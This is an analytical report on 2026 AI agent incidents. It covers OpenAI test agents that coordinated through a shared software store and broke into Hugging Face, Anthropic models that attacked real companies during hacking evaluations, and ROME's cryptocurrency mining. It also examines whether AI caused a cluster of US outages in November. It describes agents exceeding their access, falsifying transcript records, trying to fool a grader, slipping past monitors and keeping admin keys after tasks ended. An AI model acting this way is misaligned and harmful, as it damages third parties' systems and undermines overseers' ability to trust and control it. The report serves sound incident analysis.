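Some incidents involving AI agents have left much better evidence than the unusual trading of March 2025. Outside researchers analysed about 1,300 transcripts in the best-documented case. The evidence for the weakest case is a few paragraphs in a technical report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a target program to obtain a secret code, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all had access to one shared service, an internal store for installing software.

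The agents used this store as a message board. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, and within hours more than 50 agents were posting. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

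Their findings and OpenAI's own technical report give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's software store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds the unauthorised access and takes the store offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a new copy of the store |
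| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it |

Over one weekend, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the "workers" that process data for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to some of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They got in partly with login credentials that others had left exposed online. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

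Hugging Face detected the attack with a system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know which model the attacker had used or who was running it. It suggested that the model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards had been bypassed, or an open one that had no safeguards, and it reported the attack to the police.

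That evidence naturally suggested that a person had directed the agents to carry out the attack, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Hugging Face could not rule this out from its records.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. The agents had stored files in a stranger's account at another company, and the staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's software store and the same stranger's account, so the two companies were investigating the same incident.

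OpenAI could have found out earlier. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the store since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around the end of that month. The staff who responded to the 27 June alert worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the store as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

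### Why the agents did it

According to early accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face reached this conclusion in its own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation on 21 July, and Fortune (2026) repeated it a week later.

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Many agents could not do this, as the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way.

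The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the grader. They searched Hugging Face mainly to find records of other runs, or the grader's code, that could show how the grading worked.

OpenAI did not use a grader that read transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out, without accessing Hugging Face.

The early explanation had some basis. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the grader and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the grader was the main motive for around 60, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for roughly 30. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the exact split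 is uncertain.

Hugging Face probably got the motive wrong because it had only a log of the agents' actions. An agent looking for answers would search many of the same datasets as one looking for details of the grading. The agents' transcripts could show which they were looking for, but OpenAI held those, and it published its first account only a day after connecting its agents to the attack.

### How far outsiders could check

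Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for their investigation. OpenAI agreed to the seven questions the investigators would answer and could remove confidential information from their report. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether similar incidents had happened before.

The investigators first had about 80 transcripts, and then about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On their third visit they received nearly 1,200, including some they already had, selected by a simpler and more transparent search. To test whether this set was complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent responsible for each. They found it in 99 cases, though with a sample of that size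 the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent.

Agents had also falsified some of the records in the larger set. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent altered the recorded result of a command or made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The fakes found were small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better ones. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsified entries.

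The agents tried to deceive an imagined grader. They also worked around automated security checks, and a few described malicious changes in harmless-sounding terms. The investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. Even though the fakes were meant for the grader, they could also mislead anyone who relies on transcripts to detect hidden control.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too much for three people to read, so the investigators spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing on having GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. This was an awkward choice, since about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The rest ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues caught several mistakes in the analysis and acknowledged that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

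Even so, the main facts are well established. Hugging Face described the attack from its own log before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's records show the same attack. The outside investigators relied on transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, but they did their own analysis. The agents clearly overstepped, because nobody with authority over Hugging Face's systems had allowed them in.

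### Anthropic's four cases

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. By the next day, 24 July, it had found three, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

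In the case with the most serious impact, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs, the model broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

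None of the three affected organisations reported the incidents. Anthropic was able to reach two of them before it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything. Members of Congress pointed out in a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for roughly three months.

The search also missed a case. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but it relied on AI agents to find those runs, and they overlooked a batch, so its transcripts were not reviewed. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained an incident from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system.

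Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 2 per cent) for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search found the known cases again, which is some evidence of its detection power, or the probability that it finds a case if one exists. But four cases are a small test, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A model may also be bad at assessing another model's excuses. Anthropic tested separate monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation led them to classify the harm as not real.

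Anthropic had to revise its explanation of the incidents as well as its count. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. By September it had tested that explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. When the evidence that the environment was real was made clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

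Anthropic now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic's error was taking its transcripts too literally, unlike the error about the Hugging Face agents' motive, where Hugging Face had no transcripts.

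Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case themselves. They have depended mostly on the company's own account of the other cases. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks.

All four cases support the claim that agents overstepped, whatever the models believed, because the owners of the systems had not given permission. They provide little evidence that agents kept resources. Mythos 5 did look for money, including cryptocurrency, but only to pay for a phone number it needed to open an email account, and it failed to get any. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. That assessment does not cover the Mythos 5 agent that AISI caught in July, which had edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

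### The German wiki and ROME

In another case, outsiders discovered more than 15,000 edits on a German wiki and attributed them to AI agents. They inferred where the agents came from using account names and visits to the site. Wikis normally keep a public history of every change, so it is easier to establish that the edits happened, and when, than to establish who made them. Anyone can choose a suggestive account name, and a visit from a company's network does not show what instructions an agent had.

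An investigator could confirm the attribution only by matching the edits to transcripts held by whoever ran the agents. If the outsiders are right, the case is evidence that the agents exceeded their instructions. It also shows that an agent can leave thousands of public traces and still be hard to identify.

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained the ROME model to work as an agent. Its origin is therefore known, but very little evidence of what it did is public. In March 2026, press reports presented it as an AI agent that had broken loose and secretly mined cryptocurrency, which means using computers to perform calculations that earn digital money.

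The team's technical report, *Let It Flow*, published about two months earlier, gives a less dramatic account. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of mining. The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept recurring, and the team compared their times with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The report states that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining, although its tasks called for neither. The team regarded this as a side effect of how it had trained the model.

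The technical report does not include:

- the transcripts of the episodes or the firewall's alerts;
- how long the mining lasted or how much it earned;
- who controlled the wallet that would have received the money;
- any check by an independent investigator.

The most important omission is who owned the wallet. If it belonged to a stranger, the agent might have installed a program with mining software hidden inside, a common criminal trick. If the agent had created the wallet and kept the keys, this would be real evidence that it had retained control of resources. The published account supports only the claim that the agent exceeded its instructions during training, and that claim rests on the developers' word.

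### Whether to call it rogue AI

The AI researcher David Krueger argues that rogue AI is already here, and the Hugging Face transcripts give that view considerable support. Nobody told the agents to attack the company, and many of them acknowledged in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. Only three to six agents in all the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

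METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies acted against users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

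Critics of the word "rogue" reply that the agents were pursuing tasks people had assigned, earned nothing, and held nothing for long. The agents fell far short of the four requirements for a self-sovereign agent.

Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help others, so the point about assigned tasks is mostly but not entirely right. For example, the agents on the message board were trying to find out what would happen if one of them shut down its own target program. That agent would almost certainly fail its task, so others recruited volunteers who had little computing budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer reasoned that it should "obey collective".

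OpenAI had not asked for this, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. However, OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, which may explain some of their behavior. The agents' joint projects were still overwhelmingly about passing the test, and the investigators did not report that the agents had any plan for what to do with power afterwards.

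It is also true that the agents held nothing for long, but their access could still be useful to other agents after they stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. When OpenAI cleaned up its systems the next day, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. This goes further than overstepping and is the best evidence so far that agents can keep resources beyond a task, if only for about a week.

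Krueger's use of "rogue" is right if the word means that agents knowingly do what nobody has allowed, but not if it implies that people could no longer stop them. Early on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

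### Hidden for months, but not in control

The time it took for someone to recognise unauthorised activity varied enormously.

| What the agents did | Began | Recognised | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | About 2 days |
| Attacked real targets during AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Took over OpenAI's software store | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
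| Broke into Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April at the earliest | 24 July | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | About 7 months |

Hugging Face detected the activity fastest because it was monitoring live systems for intruders. Anthropic's cases stayed hidden longest because no one was looking for them, although Anthropic had the transcripts all along. The table includes only cases that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how long such activity typically stays hidden.

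Hidden control requires both concealment and lasting influence that people cannot readily take back. The takeover of OpenAI's software store came closest. For nine days, agents had unauthorized administrator access to a system that much of OpenAI's research relied on, along with an account designed to persist. Staff had received an alert but had not understood how serious it was.

Once they understood, they took the store offline the same day. Agents later got back in, first through a new weakness and then with the leftover keys. OpenAI ended the problem by removing the store from that research environment and shutting down the models responsible. A bank with a similar problem in its payment system would find it much harder to switch the system off.

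No agent in these cases is known to have influenced payments or markets, and none kept control of a system once its owner fully understood what was happening.

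## The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, seven well-known organisations in the United States had outages, some of which also affected other countries. After months of news about agents breaking out of tests, many people were ready to suspect AI.

Most of the explanations come from the organisations themselves, as reported by Outlook India, The Free Press Journal's *Tech Outages*, The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* and others. The exception is Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software. *Tech outages*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, explains Workday's outage without naming a source.

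| Organisation | Date | Effect | Stated cause | Who stated it | Independent confirmation by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 Nov | Email down for nearly 24 hours, with reports from 74 countries | An old software bug, extra traffic and reduced server capacity | Microsoft | None known |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 Nov | No departures nationwide for nearly five hours | A new network device set off a flood of messages | The FAA and its contractor, in different versions | Partial: a supplier also describes the overload, but no outside inquiry has finished |
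| Workday | 13–14 Nov | Payroll and personnel services disrupted at thousands of companies | A backup test that went wrong | The New Indian Express | None known |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 Nov | Delayed transactions, including some at other banks | A software bug in hardware on the bank's premises | The bank | None known |
| United Airlines | 16 Nov | Departures delayed for about 1 hour 40 minutes | An equipment problem | The airline | None known |
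| National Security Agency (NSA) | From 17 Nov | Intermittent failure of a classified internal network | Routine maintenance, including a software patch | The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | Unnamed sources only |
| Apple | 17 Nov | App Store, Apple Pay and iCloud sign-in disrupted | An internal update | Apple | None known |

Outside confirmation is usually scarce a few weeks after an outage because the companies hold the logs. They know their own systems best, but they also have a reason to blame a bug rather than a break-in. Outsiders can at least ask whether a company's explanation is detailed enough for someone to prove it wrong.

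According to Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary report traced the outage to a July patch for its gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. The patch contained a bug that did no harm at first. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved its Teams service onto the same gateway as email, which greatly increased the traffic. About 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already unavailable. When some servers failed, an automatic system moved their users to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. More than 80 per cent of the gateway servers stopped responding in less than two hours.

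Microsoft also ruled out cyber activity and AI agents as causes. If that is right, the largest of the seven outages did not involve an AI overstepping, keeping resources or secretly holding control. An AI coding tool could still have written the faulty July patch, but there is no public evidence that one did.

### Four accounts of the FAA failure

The grounding of flights began with work at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, was installing a Juniper device that connects old parts of the network to newer ones. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports what Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House committee about the job on 1 December. A technician tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When he tried again on 13 November, he had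 difficulty because the main fibre-optic line had a fault he didn't know about. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which flooded the network with messages via a backup copper line.

The older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, CNN reported. Radio and radar became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude.

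The evening before the hearing, L3Harris had blamed an incompatibility between two types of router (devices that direct data through a network), made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre.

Cisco, which made the older routers, blamed the contractor, L3Harris. In a postmortem seen by The Wall Street Journal, Cisco concluded that L3Harris had put Juniper devices at the edge of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on, when devices configured that way belonged nearer the centre. Cisco also concluded that L3Harris had prolonged the failure by detecting the instability late.

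Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, said the device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it.

The accounts conflict on several points:

- **Compatibility.** L3Harris says the two kinds of equipment were incompatible. Cisco and the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, say they work together if someone integrates them properly.
- **The repair.** L3Harris says it has asked "the router manufacturer" to change its software, but won't say which manufacturer. HPE says it received no such request, and that its device is not a router at all, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. The Wall Street Journal's sources say the request went to Cisco.
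- **Installation or design.** Bedford blamed a bad installation but also a "design flaw" that nobody noticed until three things went wrong together. At a Senate hearing on 2 December, Duffy called it "our vendor's error", according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.
- **The logs.** Duffy told senators that L3Harris had refused to hand over its logs from that day. The company said FAA officials had had access to them at its headquarters since 14 November, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

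Senator Maria Cantwell asked why one installation had caused so much trouble when 68 earlier ones had caused none. Bedford's rare combination of faults would explain the difference. But the earlier installations may not all have been free of trouble. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that a second device, installed in Texas a few weeks before, had also malfunctioned.

All the parties have money at stake. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million in the 2026 fiscal year, its suppliers want to protect their reputations, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. They disagree about who caused the flood of messages, but none of them disputes that it happened, and no step in their accounts requires an AI agent.

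A similar outage occurred in November 2009, before AI agents existed, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic and delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights. The FAA found that a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed.

Bedford's analysis is still preliminary, and Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. An inspector with the full logs should be able to settle most of the argument.

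Counts of the cancelled flights range from nearly 10,000 to more than 19,000, mostly because they cover different periods. The FAA recorded 12,462 cancellations on 13 November alone, and noted that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Travel Noire, citing Reuters, reports more than 18,000 over three days, which leaves at least 5,500 for the following two days, when airlines were still moving aircraft and crews back into place. Aviation analysts estimated more than 19,000. Burke's figure of nearly 10,000 is harder to reconcile with the others, because it supposedly includes the aftermath but is lower than the FAA's count for the first day. It may be an early count, or it may leave out cancellations with other causes.

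### What Mullin said, and what it became

Fox News interviewed Mullin on the day of the Chase and United outages. He said a technology expert had told him, "I believe that it's the SI", arguing that "these programs aren't designed to work as fast as SI is". Mullin compared the effect of self-repairing code on older systems to altering a building plan: "When you change one thing in a house, everything else starts changing." He said the theory "kind of makes sense".

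In the same interview he called the outages unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with the expert's theory, which gives them a common cause, unless he meant that AI was setting off separate failures in separate places. He didn't name a program, a change it had made or a system it had overloaded.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Mullin had said that somebody else's theory kind of made sense. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented this in its headline as Mullin's own judgement of what probably happened. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that people on social media blamed "rogue AI". Blaming rogue AI goes further than the expert's theory, which was that software made changes people had asked for or at least allowed.

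The FAA's use of AI also raised suspicion. On 10 November, three days before the ground stop, the agency announced that it would extend an AI-supported tool called SMART to all 22 of its high-altitude centres. SMART combines about 200 streams of data to help specialists make recommendations to human operators. After the failure, people on social media blamed SMART, according to M24's *Axios*. Government officials and the tool's developer said it had nothing to do with the failure, which fits the accounts of what happened in El Dorado.

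To support the AI theory, Rebel News' *Rubio says there is no evidence a week of outages at Microsoft* cited incidents from the previous month, such as a test in which an AI model sent police a false tip about a murder. None of these incidents connects an agent to any of the seven outages.

### The hearing and the senator's doubts

On 18 November the House Homeland Security Committee questioned Mullin, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and FBI deputy director Christopher Raia. Clayton called the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (The Vanguard USA, *DNI Clayton*, 2026). He acknowledged that their timing raised questions, "and it should" (Lonsdorf, *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages*, 2026). When a congressman asked whether his gut told him it was a coincidence, Clayton said yes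 and that the facts supported him (Profil, *Глава нацразведки США назвал серию недавних сбоев в IT‑системах совпадением*).

FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* reported Raia's statement that the FBI had seen "no malicious activity as of today". Mullin repeated that he was 98 per cent confident that no adversary was responsible. Two days earlier, he had given as reasons that nobody had claimed responsibility and that investigators saw no suspicious traffic going in or out.

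The officials' testimony was mainly about deliberate attacks and came before anyone had fully explained the FAA failure, so it is better evidence of the lack of signs of an intruder than of what went wrong. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave a more useful argument in WKNO's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026). Ransomware attackers demand payment and usually disrupt systems for at least a day. A state trying to destroy something would also cause longer outages, while spies would probably cause no visible outage.

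Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, told reporters that if the outages were unconnected, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*. TMZ's *Sen. Josh Hawley Says Outages Feel Like Possible Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026) quotes him as saying that his first thought had been a cyberattack, but also, "Maybe I'm wrong. I hope I'm wrong." He also asked for a full investigation and complained that nobody had briefed senators.

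Some specialists shared part of his doubt. In *‘It’s not fine’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent behind the failures was very unlikely but impossible to rule out.

### How big a coincidence was it?

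Whether the cluster was improbable depends on how often major outages happen anyway. Suppose they arrive independently, at an average rate of λ a week. The number in any one week then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur at random times:

P(k outages in a week) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The chance of seven or more in a week, p, is 1 minus the sum of the results for k = 0 to 6. The chance that this happens in at least one of the year's 52 weeks is 1 − (1 − p)⁵².

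| Average number of major outages a week | Chance of seven or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 21% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 83% |

Hawley has good reason to be surprised by the cluster if outages average one a week, but if they average three a week, a year without such a cluster would be more surprising than a year with one.

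The table also understates the chances because it divides the year into fixed weeks. People would have noticed seven outages between a Thursday and the next Tuesday just as readily as between a Monday and a Sunday. If the seven days can start at any time, the chances for the year rise to roughly 2, 60 and 99 per cent.

The base rate depends on what counts as major. ThousandEyes, a monitoring service, had logged 12 major outages in 2025 by mid-November, or about one every four weeks, according to *Why it feels like your favorite websites keep going down* (Eadicicco, 2025). At that rate, the chance that at least one calendar week in a year would have seven is about one in 1.5 million. But the same service counted 417 network outages in the United States in one week of July 2026, according to Network World's *2026 network outage report and internet health check* (2026). If all of those counted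 as major, seven in a week would be very few.

Neither figure fits the November list. A count of major internet outages would probably leave out a spy agency's internal network and an airline's equipment problem. To judge the coincidence fairly, someone would have to define an outage first, then use that definition to count outages in November and in ordinary weeks.

People compiled the November list after the fact and could have chosen different incidents. The Free Press Journal adds failures at Amazon's cloud business, the Marriott hotel chain and Anthropic's Claude. A longer list makes the week look worse, but smaller incidents are also more common, so the base rate should rise too. The list also depends on the dates it covers. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) begins with a Google Cloud failure on 20 October, and The New Indian Express includes one at Delta Air Lines on 22 November.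 With those two added, the list has nine outages in just under five weeks, or fewer than two a week.

Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received 6.4 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number, according to UA.News' *Downdetector logs 6.4 million US outage reports in a week*. Nearly 3.9 million of these concerned Microsoft. The remaining 2.5 million or so were a little over one and a half times the usual weekly total. Most of the increase therefore came from one very large outage rather than from many happening together.

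The number of services with problems was also high but not a record. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) quotes an analyst at Ookla, which owns Downdetector, as saying that the number was higher in the week to 16 November than in "all but a few weeks" of the past year. It also reports an analysis by the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, which would make it unusual but not unprecedented.

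It is also unclear whether outages are becoming more common. Mark Giles, Ookla's research director, said that days with more than 50,000 US reports about one company had generally become rarer since 2022, but The New Indian Express cites trackers that found many more cloud outages in 2026 than before. They could both be right, because Giles was describing public complaints while the trackers measure technical faults.

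The calculation also assumes that outages are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the usual rate is one a week, but in four busy weeks of the year it rises to four. The average over the whole year is then only 1.23 a week. If outages came at that average rate all year, the chance of a week with seven or more would be about 1.5 per cent. With the four busy weeks, it is about 38 per cent. (These rates are invented.)

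November weeks can be busy for an ordinary reason. *Is Everything Broken?*, a Rands in Repose post by someone who has run online services, recalls that companies make many complex changes in the two or three weeks before the Black Friday sales. Marlin may therefore be right that the outages had something in common, even if no one coordinated them.

### Patches for flaws that AI found

Some officials and analysts think that the shared cause was a wave of security updates and that AI contributed indirectly. AI tools now find software flaws very quickly. Companies hurry to patch these flaws before attackers can use them, and a hurried patch can break the system.

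Patching has increased. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its monthly update in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur. Krebs thought AI-assisted searches for flaws, and the patching that followed, probably linked the outages to some extent, but he said there was no available evidence of a common patch. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, blamed the pressure to patch many systems at once.

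The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Clayton said the agency's network trouble came from patching PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and unnamed sources told reporters he was broadly right. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, AI tools found a serious flaw in PHP in October. But The Vanguard USA notes that it remains unknown whether AI or a person found the flaw the NSA patched.

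The theory fits the other outages less well. Microsoft's bug arrived in a patch in July, but the company also blamed later changes in traffic and capacity. Apple blamed an update without saying what it was for. The FAA's contractor was replacing old equipment, and Workday was reportedly testing a backup. The Cato Institute attributes the banks' problems to security patches as well, but Chase mentioned only a software bug. On the evidence so far, hurried patching could account for two or three of the seven outages, which would still make the cluster less of a coincidence.

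The patching theory is easy to confuse with the one Mullin passed on, because in both the outages result from the speed of AI. In the theory Mullin passed on, AI changes the code and the changes spread through old systems, whereas the patching theory only requires AI to find the flaws, and people can write and install every fix themselves. A company could check the patching theory by looking at which update it installed before a failure, why it needed that update and how long it spent testing the update.

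Rands in Repose suggests another indirect effect of AI. Companies that expected AI to make their staff more productive have laid people off, including some who understood how old systems worked but had never written it down. This is plausible, but the post gives no evidence that these layoffs contributed to any of the November outages.

### What people believed

While companies were still looking for causes, rumours spread that the world's internet and banking systems would shut down on 17 November. The US government had scheduled a test of its emergency alert system for that day, which seems to have started the rumours. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a popular video that listed an "AI takeover" among the possibilities. Shoppers had bought most of the expensive generators on the Costco website by the time the test took place, and no blackout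 occurred.

Automated accounts helped spread such theories. On 19 November, Axios's "Bots fueled tech outage conspiracy theories" reported an estimate by the analysis company PeakMetrics that suspected bots had written about 30 per cent of the conspiratorial posts about the outages. Life.ru's *Банки, почта и самолёты* puts the share at 26 per cent for Microsoft, 28 per cent for Chase, 31 per cent for Bank of America and 34 per cent for Workday. PeakMetrics could not establish who ran the accounts. A spokeswoman said many were trying to manipulate the platforms' algorithms, which suggests that they wanted attention more than belief in a particular theory.

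The estimate depends on how well the company can recognise a bot. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of posts by bots but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of posts by people. If it flags 30 per cent of all posts, bots wrote only about 17 per cent of them. If it wrongly flags just 5 per cent of posts by people, the true share is about 33 per cent. (These error rates are illustrative and are not PeakMetrics' own.)

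In October, politicians falsely claimed that Russian propaganda accounts had gone quiet after Ukraine bombed data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex. Mother Jones' *Drone strikes didn't take out a Russian bot farm* (2026) explained that the traffic that had fallen came from web crawlers, programs that index pages for a search engine and that people also call bots. Garbage Day's *Ukraine can't bomb all the bad posts away* adds that social media activity of every kind has become harder to study. Even if the 30 per cent figure is right, accounts that PeakMetrics did not suspect wrote the other 70 per cent of the posts.

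Polls are a better guide to what people thought. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* surveyed 1,050 likely US voters on 18, 19 and 22 November, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Forty-six per cent thought the problems were "part of a coordinated cyber-attack on U.S. infrastructure", 28 per cent thought they were "just a coincidence" and 26 per cent were not sure.

None of those answers mentions AI, so the poll didn't measure how many people blamed it. Someone who accepted the patching theory would also have struggled to answer, because a wave of patches is neither an attack nor quite a coincidence.

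In a daily question on 19 November, *Which comes closer to your view about the technology outages* (2026), YouGov asked about outages that "have affected companies and government agencies in the U.S. this month". People can pick the statement closest to their view without being at all sure of it. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports a separate poll for The Economist on 20–23 November, in which two-thirds of Americans said major outages had happened more often than usual lately. In the same poll, 65 per cent were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems, including 27 per cent who were very worried.

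Such polls measure belief and can give some idea of how far people trust official explanations. They can't show what caused an outage, because the respondents had not seen the logs. Distrust of the government also long predates the outages. *America’s Outages Expose A Crisis Of Trust* (Al-Aqidi, 2026) cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 59 per cent of Americans trusted Washington to do what is right only some of the time, and another 17 per cent never did.

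Rasmussen began polling voters on the day of the House hearing. More voters attributed the outages to an attack than to coincidence, even though officials had been denying an attack for days. There was no similar poll from before the hearing, so nobody can tell whether the testimony changed any minds.

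## Why hidden control is hard to test

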